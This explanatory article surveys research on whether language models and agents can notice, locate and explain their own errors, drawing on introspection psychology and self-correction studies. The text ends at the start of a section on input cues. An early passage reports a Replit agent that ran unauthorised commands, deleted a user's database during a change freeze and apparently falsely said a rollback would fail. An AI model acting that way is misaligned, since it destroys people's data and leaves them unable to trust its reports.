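# Can AI systems correctly diagnose the causes of their own past mistakes?

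## What would count as a correct diagnosis?

Self-diagnosis, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a system's own statement of what caused an error it made. These systems are mostly language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text, and agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or search the web over many steps. When older software failed, an engineer had to reconstruct the cause from logs. A language model nearly always gives a fluent answer when asked why it got something wrong. That answer can affect what the user does next, such as which line of code they change or whether they give the model the same task again. Researchers test whether the answer is true by intervention. They change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the error goes away.

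In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries". It also told Lemkin, apparently falsely, that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. Lemkin could test the claim about the rollback by trying one, but the claim about panic is harder to check. It fits the events and is the reason a frightened employee might give, but to establish it, somebody would have had to restart the agent many times from the same point, without the empty queries, and count how often it left the database intact.

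### Noticing, locating, explaining and repairing

In everyday use, "self-correction" can mean any of four tasks. Suppose a model adds up an invoice and gives £1,460 when the correct total is £1,640. It notices the error if it can tell that the total is wrong. It locates the error if it can point to the line where two digits were swapped. It names the cause if it can tell why they were swapped, for instance because an older invoice earlier in the conversation came to £1,460. It repairs the error if it writes £1,640.

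Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. A model can correct the total by redoing the sum without knowing why it failed the first time. It can also recognise a mistake and be unable to stop making it. Anthropic called this "answer thrashing" in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the test report a developer publishes with a model). In one episode, the model worked out the correct answer, kept writing a memorised wrong one, and then wrote that a demon had possessed it. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same loop in training, in which the model tries to write one word, produces another, recognises each slip as it happens and slips again on the next attempt. It usually recovers eventually, but occasionally gives up and submits an empty answer. In these episodes,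 the model notices and locates its mistakes almost perfectly but repeatedly fails to repair them, and its claim about a demon does not explain why they occur.

### Where a cause can lie

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in the text so far as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. The function's output for a given text depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed while people use the model. As the model processes a text, it also computes other numbers, called activations, which are specific to that text.

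The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or tool results, and what the model has written so far. Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning that comes before the answer. It is also part of the context window and influences what the model writes next.

With that much in place, take an agent that reports a company's revenue for 2025 and gives the 2024 figure. The cause can lie in four places:

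- In the input. The annual report that the user attached prints the 2024 figure under a 2025 heading. An investigator tests this with a counterfactual input, the same prompt with one element removed or altered.
- In a step of the work. The agent opened the wrong file early on, and everything afterwards relied on it. The full record of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions is its trajectory, and the test is to edit the suspect step and run the agent again from there.
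- In the internal computation. Some part of the network that copies the nearest number after the word "revenue" outweighed another part that matches figures to years. The test is ablation, which means switching off part of the computation to see what depended on it.
- In the training data. Thousands of web pages gave the 2024 figure and hardly any gave the newer one. Retraining the model without those pages would settle the matter, but it costs so much that researchers usually estimate the effect instead.

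All four explanations could be true of the same wrong figure. Training sets the weights, and the weights and the input produce the activations. The activations produce a step, which then becomes part of the input to the next one. So "the heading was wrong" and "my training favoured the older figure" can both be correct. Which one counts as the diagnosis depends on who is asking, because the user can fix a heading but only the developer can change the training data. A fair test of self-diagnosis has to specify where to look for the cause, then intervene there and compare the model's answer with the result.

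### What a model has to go on

A model asked "why did you do that?" can reread the transcript in its context window, much as an outside reader could. It can also use general knowledge of how models fail, because its training data contain a lot of writing on the subject. It may also be able to draw on its own internal states. This last ability is called introspection, which means reporting an internal state through a process that depends on the state itself. If introspection works, the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of the same text lacks.

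Opinions differ on whether a model has any access to the process that produced its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, argues that it has none and that it produces an explanation by the same process that produced the answer. This argument rests on how the systems work, but a model writing an explanation can also read from the activations at earlier positions in the text, so traces of whatever produced the error are still available. To find out whether the model uses those traces when it explains itself, researchers have to alter an internal state and see whether the report changes too.

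Some questions about a model's past have no answer inside the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows this for choices, though not for mistakes, using a game in which a model sees ten numbered options and is told to choose one secretly. When the experimenters then asked for the choice, the answers scattered over the ten options. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript, and so the same model state, and nothing in that state singled out one option, so the model had no choice to forget. When the experimenters wrote "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" into the context, the model put about 99.9% of its answer probability on that option. When they let a random draw pick an option and placed the result in the history, later answers followed it in about 99% of cases. So models can hold a hidden choice once something has supplied one. A user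 who asks what the model "was really thinking" before it answered may be asking about something that never existed, and the model will probably answer anyway.

The same reasoning applies to chance. If a model gives a wrong answer in two runs out of ten on an identical prompt, nothing in the model distinguishes the bad runs from the good ones until the random draw first picks a different token. A diagnosis can explain why the error rate is 20%, but only the draw explains why one run failed and another didn't.

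Diagnosis is harder when the question comes in a new session. Suppose the user writes the next day, "Yesterday you gave me the wrong revenue figure. Why?" The weights are the same unless the developer has replaced the model overnight. But unless the product keeps notes between sessions, the attached report, the tool results, the chain of thought and the activations computed from them are gone. The model has only the user's one-sentence description and general knowledge of how models fail, so it is no better placed to explain the error than a knowledgeable outsider. Pasting the old transcript into the new session restores the words, though often not all of them, because many products hide the developer's instructions and the full chain of thought from the user. The model also processes the pasted conversation as a quoted document inside a different prompt, so its activations are not exactly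 the ones that produced the error.

### The counterfactual test

Researchers who study explanations call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it names what the output actually depended on. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. A model can answer wrongly and faithfully explain how it reached that answer, or it can give a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. People reading a model's diagnosis of its own mistake are in the same situation.

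Telling the two qualities apart requires a criterion for what counts as a cause. Under the usual counterfactual criterion, a factor caused an error if the error would not have occurred without it, with everything else held fixed. For systems that behave partly at random, the criterion compares error rates instead. If p₁ is the error rate with the factor present and p₀ is the rate with it removed, the size of the effect is p₁ − p₀.

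Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice chemistry question, and the prompt includes the note "A colleague thinks the answer is C." The right answer is A, but the model answers C in all ten runs. When only the note is removed, it answers C in two of ten runs and A in the other eight. Asked why it went wrong, the model replies that it misremembered a boiling point.

The effect of the note is 1.0 − 0.2, or 0.8. Dividing by p₁ gives the share of errors that would not have happened without the note, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, which is also 0.8, assuming the note never prevents an error. So of the ten wrong answers, about eight happened because of the note and about two would have happened anyway. Without the note, the model answers correctly four times in five, so its memory of the boiling point was mostly good enough. Models do misremember things, so the model's own explanation may well hold for those two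 errors, but it omits the note, which caused most of the others.

Testing only the note cannot show whether the self-diagnosis was false or just incomplete, so the investigator can also test the model's proposed cause by leaving the note in place and adding the correct boiling point to the prompt. If the model still answers C ten times out of ten, its shaky memory did not cause the error. If the errors drop to one in ten, the shaky memory and the note were both necessary, and the self-diagnosis was incomplete but not false.

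*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns the same idea into a test that needs no list of candidate causes. The paper's premise is that people who read a faithful explanation should get better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. One observer sees only the model's answer, another sees the answer and its explanation, and both predict what the model will do on a nearby counterfactual input. In the chemistry example, an observer who believes the boiling-point explanation would expect the error to persist without the note, and would be wrong eight times in ten.

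### When there is no single cause

In a variation of this example, the prompt contains both the colleague's note and an attached answer sheet with C ticked. Either hint alone is enough to mislead the model.

| What the prompt contains | Wrong answers in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Note and ticked sheet | 10 |
| Ticked sheet only | 10 |
| Note only | 10 |
| Neither | 2 |

If an investigator removes only the note from the full prompt, the error rate doesn't change, so they conclude that the note was harmless. Removing only the ticked sheet gives the same result. Neither hint counts as a cause under this one-at-a-time test, even though together they account for eight errors in ten. Causes like these are redundant, which makes it misleading to speak of "the" cause. One remedy is to test sets of factors and call the pair the cause. Another is to test each hint with the other absent. Each then raises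 the error rate from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10, so both count as causes.

If a model answers "I followed the colleague's note", its grade depends on the test, because the answer fails the one-at-a-time test and passes the other. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that an explanation is unfaithful if it credits certain words and the prediction stays the same when those words are masked. That inference fails when hints are redundant, because the model could be right about the note even though it would give the same wrong answer without it.

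According to the same paper, the underlying difficulty is that removal tests treat each part of the input as contributing independently of the rest. Without that assumption, researchers have to test combinations of parts. Ten candidate passages have 1,024 possible combinations, so running each one ten times takes 10,240 runs. Most researchers therefore remove one part at a time and accept that they will miss some causes.

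### Why one run proves little

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to experiments that treat the output of a single run as decisive, because identical models given identical inputs can produce different answers and explanations from run to run. In the chemistry example, the model answers C with the note, but one time in five it also answers C without it, so a single run of each prompt has a one in five chance of missing the note's effect. A single comparison can also suggest a cause where there is none. If a model gets a question wrong half the time, and an irrelevant detail is added to the prompt, then in a quarter of single comparisons the model will be wrong with the detail and right without it, and the detail will appear to have caused the error. Ten runs of each prompt are much more reliable. If the note made no difference, a split of 10 C answers with it against 2 without it would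 occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

Some problems remain even with repeated runs. Models are sensitive to changes that no person would think relevant, such as the position paper's example of a deleted comma that changes the output. Removing a hint also changes the prompt's length and punctuation, so an investigator needs a control that removes a harmless sentence of similar length instead. Models may also act as if deleted information were still present. For example, they sometimes still assign a sentiment to a text after researchers have removed every word that carried sentiment, presumably because they fall back on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude from these problems that existing tests do not suit self-explanations. That seems too strong for the narrow question of whether a given hint produced a given error, where repeated runs and a control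 edit answer most of the objections, but it is a fair warning about any general score for "faithfulness". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point. Researchers rely on proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model.

Raw accuracy can also be a misleading way to score diagnoses. Suppose researchers ask a model whether each of 100 candidate causes, presented one at a time, contributed to an error, and interventions show that 20 did and 80 did not. A model that always answers no is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the causes. A second model answers yes to 16 of the 20 true causes and, wrongly, to 24 of the 80 false ones. It is right only 72% of the time, but it is plainly better at diagnosis. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the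 hit rate on true causes and the correct-rejection rate on false ones. The model that always answers no scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, which is chance, and a model that always answers yes scores the same. The second model scores (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75.

### People asked the same question

Psychologists were testing people's explanations of their own behavior by experiment long before anyone could ask a machine to explain itself. The classic work, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), reviews earlier studies and adds several new ones. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have played a part, virtually all denied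 it.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning the related pairs doubled how often they gave target words such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as the reason, writing instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had. These reports had little relation to the pairs' actual effect, since nobody reported an influence for some words, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

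Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked what caused their behaviour judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than consult a memory of the process, and that this judgment feels like looking inward. If this is right, outsiders who only hear the situation described should give the same answers. An experiment with a job application supported this prediction. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details in the file, including her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed at the same effects. On intelligence, where people know that grades should count, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects and observers' guesses 0.98. On liking, sympathy and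 flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better or worse.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only when it is more accurate than one an observer could give from a general description of the case. Researchers now apply this standard to language models.

The paper has weaknesses, several of which it lists. The researchers chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. The stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient for the response, so people who named something else may have been naming another real cause, as the chemistry model might have been with its boiling point. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

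Later experiments tested whether individuals would explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. The rest of the time, they explained the false choice with as much confidence and detail as they explained real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, which is an example of confabulation, a sincere-sounding but invented account of why one did something. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so their real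 choice still influenced their explanations. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect in shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who detected no more than a third of the swaps.

Wu (2026) applied the method to language models in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifteen models each compared two responses to a prompt and picked the better one. The experimenter then thanked each model for picking the other response and asked why that response was stronger. The models were explaining preferences rather than mistakes, but they were still explaining their own output. Nine of them accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called a response unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen that response.

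Some models' good scores depended on having their written reasons in the transcript. When the models had given only the letter of their choice, four of the fifteen accepted the false account more often. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models stayed close to perfect with or without written reasons, which Wu attributes to their rereading the two responses. Neither pattern requires a memory of having chosen, since both can be explained by what the models could read in the transcript.

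According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the pessimistic 1977 claims about people went too far. The best recent evidence against those claims comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed in nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, the reported and actual weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

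Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, but the observers still did worse than the participants. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that observers can't see. *Worth the Weight* tested people and language models on a similar task with homes. ChatGPT 4o reported its own weights less accurately than people did, while more advanced models reported theirs well.

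Both bodies of evidence can be right, because they concern different kinds of cause. The renters in the newer studies reported on size and kitchen quality, which the task showed them and which anyone would expect to matter. The researchers had also told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers in 1977 failed to report that the position of a pair of stockings on a table had influenced their choice. A ticked answer sheet or an older invoice further up the page is more like the position of the stockings than the size of a house. People's ability to report why they chose a house to rent is therefore limited grounds for optimism about diagnosing errors.

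## Can a model tell that it was wrong, and where?

Before a model can explain an error, it usually has to know that it made one and where. An agent that reports a wrong revenue figure won't look for a cause if it treats the figure as correct. If it knows the figure is wrong but blames its arithmetic when it actually opened the wrong file, it will explain a step that it did correctly. Users can point out an error that the model missed, but they can rarely say which step went wrong. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well models detect and locate errors, mostly on maths and logic problems, where wrong answers are easy to identify.

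### The early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer without outside feedback. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again. OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score fell further on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so the model tended to switch to one of them when asked to reconsider.

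Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that many of those gains depended on the answer key. Experimenters had used the key to stop each review once the answer was right, so the model could not go on to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the score fell to 75.1%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

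Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, separated finding a mistake from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. In one solution, PaLM 2 was putting four words in alphabetical order and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, although its final answer included the word and was right. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or said there was none for 52.9% of the solutions. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, was right on 24.7% at best.

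The researchers then used the true location of each mistake. They deleted the wrong step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 rewrite that step until it produced a different version, and let it finish from there. In puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the rewriting started at a random step. On the other four tasks, starting at the true location corrected 18% to 37% of wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% for a random step. Tyen and colleagues took this as evidence that finding the mistake was the main obstacle. But the experiment didn't test whether PaLM 2 could explain its mistakes, because it never had to say what was wrong with the deleted step.

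*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these studies, found no reliable evidence that a model could improve its answers to general tasks just by criticising them. Self-correction worked when the model had trustworthy outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or when its developers had trained it on many corrections. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers the model can check part by part. Some positive results came from unfair comparisons, in which the first answer was worse than the model could have given.

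### What training has changed

Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes doing this for competition maths with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Before this training, the model fixed 9.5% of its wrong answers on a second attempt and changed 15.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Afterwards, those figures were 14.5% and 1.4%, and second attempts now raised its accuracy by 4.4 points. The larger change was that the model had learned to leave right answers alone.

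Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, which often includes remarks such as "Wait, let me check that". Much of this checking leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that, in eight reasoning models, over 90% of the reflections after a first candidate answer confirmed it. That is often the right outcome, since many first answers are correct, but the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the checks DeepSeek-R1 wrote after giving an answer corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. Both papers counted only checks made after the model reached an answer, so their figures exclude any mistakes it fixed before that.

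Results from 2026 are better where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models a logic problem called SAT, which asks for true or false values that make a long formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Having the models review their answers once removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 9.3%, which is close to what would happen if it had little idea which answers were wrong.

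Overall accuracy can hide how well a model notices its errors. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects of a review. If a is the model's accuracy at the first attempt, R is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and H is the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)R − aH

Reviewing its answers makes a model more accurate only when a, the share it first got right, is below R/(R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers it fixes and H is the share of right answers it spoils. When Llama-3.1-70B reviewed its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, it fixed 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled 5.4% of the right ones, which puts the break-even point at about 87%. Its first answers were already 89% correct, so it fixed 122 answers but spoiled 159, and its accuracy fell by about a point. With the same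 two rates, a model that started at 70% would have gained almost seven points. The more accurate a model is, the better it has to be at telling its wrong answers from its right ones for a review to help. Zhang tested 28 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on these questions, and reviewing lowered accuracy in 20 of them. More forceful instructions to reconsider did more harm.

Locating errors remains difficult, at least for smaller models. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four of them on more than 15,000 chains of thought and traced the failure of self-correction mainly to poor monitoring during reasoning. When the experimenters wrote a statement of low confidence into the chain of thought, the models turned away from wrong paths. But even when given an error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so finding the mistake is not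 the only obstacle. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models also struggled to find the first wrong step in students' solutions, even with a correct solution to compare.

### The same error in a different place

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it knows the answer but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) introduces a test to distinguish these cases. Chat models receive a conversation as one long text, with labels called roles that mark which parts come from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. The test relies on the fact that an experimenter can write anything under any role, including the model's own.

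Tsui took questions and wrote wrong answers to them, from "1 + 1 is 3" to multi-step maths solutions with a mistake in the working. In one condition, the wrong answer appeared in the model's own turn and the model continued from there. In the other, the same wrong answer appeared in the user's message and the model replied to it. The "blind spot" is the proportion of the model's success with the user's error that disappears when the error is its own:

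blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user had made the mistake, so it was clearly able to answer them. When the mistake was in its own turn, it reached the right answer 42.7% of the time, which is a blind spot of 57%. Over all three sets of questions, the blind spot averaged 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with an average of 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected its own errors more often than the user's.

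Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In the example conversations that developers use to train ordinary chat models, the typical answer contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "But", while in two large collections of reasoning examples it contains 30 to 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Tsui also shifted two models' activations towards the pattern produced by errors in a user's message, and the models then corrected more of the errors in their own turns.

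Because every answer in the benchmark is wrong, any word that encourages doubt can only help there. In ordinary use, "Wait" would also follow right answers, and Zhang's harm rates suggest that it would make some of those worse. A second limit is that Tsui planted the errors, including sums that these models would almost never get wrong themselves. When Tsui took real mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model's real errors often come from gaps in what it knows, and attributing the errors to a user doesn't fill those gaps. The 64.5% figure is good evidence that roles affect self-correction, but it doesn't show how many real errors a model could fix.

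### One wrong claim under five labels

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, examined the effect of roles more closely. They had a model work through a problem and then inserted a false claim into its reasoning as if the model had written it, for instance that 5 × 16 = 96. They let the model carry on for two more turns and kept only the problems on which it failed to correct the claim. Then they told it to audit its reasoning and to name any wrong intermediate result. They did this in five ways:

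- with no further copy of the claim, so that it appeared only in the model's own thoughts
- with a copy in a message from the user
- with the same user message, but beginning "Wait,"
- with a copy presented as the output of a calculator
- with a copy in a block of text labelled "memory" in the system message, where developers put instructions

The copies and the instruction to audit were byte-for-byte identical. Another language model then judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows results for some of the models, with 30 problems per cell.

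| Model and task | Named the error, claim only in own thoughts | Named the error, most effective label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |
| Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, maths | 53% | 83% (memory) |
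| gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, maths | 77% | 93% (user or memory) |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label produced a statistically significant increase, and the best label added between 23 and 93 points. The individual figures are rough because each cell had only 30 problems; a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 85%. Reasoning models mostly started higher, so they had less to gain. The increase for gpt-oss-20B was not significant, and in a smaller check DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time under every label.

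Models often solved the problem correctly without naming the error. When the wrong claim appeared only in their own thoughts, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B named it in 17% and 0% of cases, yet their final answers were right in 77% and 70%. They had worked out the correct value again and used it without comment. The labels changed how often the models said that something had been wrong, but no label significantly changed the share of right final answers. For Llama, the memory label raised explicit corrections from 0% to 87%, while right answers went from 70% to 57%, a drop that could be due to chance. A user who receives a right answer has no reason to ask about a wrong step in the reasoning. But a right answer without a correction doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, because it could have solved the problem again without comparing the new value with the wrong one.

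In other versions of the experiment, repeating the claim inside the model's own thoughts barely helped (23% against 17% for Qwen2.5-72B), so a reminder was not enough. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%. Replacing "memory" in the label with a nonsense word lowered it from 70% to 30%. Chen and colleagues suggest that chat models have learned to answer claims made by others but not to identify and reject a sentence in their own reasoning. That fits the behaviour, but they found nothing in the model's internal representations that predicted which errors it would name.

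The result applies only narrowly to self-diagnosis because the researchers planted the claim, chose problems the model had already failed, and then showed it the sentence that was wrong. To use the method on a real error, someone would first have to find the error.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) separately measured how well models noticed, located and repaired errors they had actually made. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder problems in a school maths collection. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions. One test asked the model whether the solution was correct, and another asked it for a corrected version.

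| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it recognised. A model can fix an error it hasn't recognised by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors and fixed about a quarter. However, Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on recognition.

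Of the three models, DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate at the first attempt but fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, in understanding the problem rather than in arithmetic. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Had DeepSeek-Chat matched GPT-3.5's rate, it would have fixed eight errors instead of five, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The models also failed on different problems. DeepSeek-Chat's 30 errors may come from the hardest problems in the set, and GPT-3.5 might have corrected no more of its errors on those.

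The evidence that the errors were deeper comes from Li, who had each model classify its own mistakes. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its mistakes as calculation slips, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-Chat, but nobody checked these labels. The published shares for DeepSeek-Chat (44%, 33% and 22%) also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30 errors, so they probably describe a smaller group of errors.

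Whether a model fixes its mistakes seems to depend more on how easy the answer is to check than on how strong the model is. Stav and colleagues compared five models that differ widely in strength, of which Gemini Pro was the strongest on every task. It fixed all of its mistakes on SAT. On a hard reasoning test, it fixed about 9% of its mistakes on open-ended questions, the lowest share of the five, but 25% on multiple-choice questions, the second highest. If stronger models' errors were harder to correct, Gemini Pro should have fixed the smallest share on every task.

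Li also tried giving each model its own guess about the error's location as a hint. Li reports that the hints hurt all three models, but the paper's figures support this for only two. GPT-3.5's corrections fell from 45 to 26 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 43 to 19, while DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 5 to 8. Li suggests that many of the guesses were wrong, which is the most likely reason for the falls, since Tyen and colleagues had found that giving models the true location helps. If so, a mistaken diagnosis can be worse than none, because it leads the model to change the wrong step.

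### Reviewing the work in a fresh session

If models overlook errors in work labeled as their own, reviewing it in a new session should help, because the work is then presented as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each piece and had the same model review it, either in the original session or in a new one that contained only the finished piece. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its findings that were real errors.

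| Type of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished piece only | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

The new session clearly did better than a second review in the original session, although the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. Its lead over a single review in the original session could have been chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song later withdrew that claim. For one run of the original-session reviews, Song had discovered that 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. Without that run, the advantage was no longer significant.

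The experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues suggest that a fresh session would help much more than it did in Song's. One possible reason is that Song's reviewers had to search whole documents for errors, whereas Chen and colleagues had already singled out the false claim. Song's reviewers missed more than 70% of the planted errors in both kinds of session. They found about half of the factual errors but fewer than one in five of those that made a piece unsuitable for its intended use.

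### Fixing an error without knowing its cause

Locating a mistake can suggest causes to test, but it doesn't show which one is right. When PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of its fourth step, rewriting that step could restore the word without revealing why it had gone missing. At the third step, PaLM 2 had set aside the two words beginning with "p" to compare their second letters, and it may have lost a word when it returned to the full list. The examples in the prompt may also have led it to expect a shorter list. An investigator could test the first explanation by replacing "phone" with a word that begins with another letter, running the puzzle many times, and counting how often a word still disappeared.

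Some errors don't come from a wrong step by the agent. If a misprinted heading causes the wrong revenue figure, as in the earlier example, the agent may have opened the right file, read the right line and copied it accurately. To find the cause, it would have to look outside its own work. Finding the cause of an agent's failure is known as failure attribution, and it can also involve searching through hundreds of steps.

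*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports that reasoning models often restart a problem without identifying why the last attempt failed. If the new attempt succeeds, the user gets a right answer, but the chain of thought doesn't explain the earlier mistake.

Few self-correction studies examine models' explanations of their own errors. One exception, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), tested six leading models on judging the age of a text's author. It compared a model's explanation of an error with its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanation could be inconsistent with both. A model may therefore explain a mistake sensibly in one session and repeat it just as confidently in the next.

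## Does a model know which part of its input led it astray?

Some errors start with something in the prompt, such as a user's wrong guess, a misprinted heading or a bad search result. These errors are the easiest to investigate because researchers can delete the suspect text and run the model again. They use the same method, called a removal test, to check models' explanations. They add a cue that points to a particular answer, check whether the model still gives that answer without the cue, and see whether the model cites the cue when it explains its answer.

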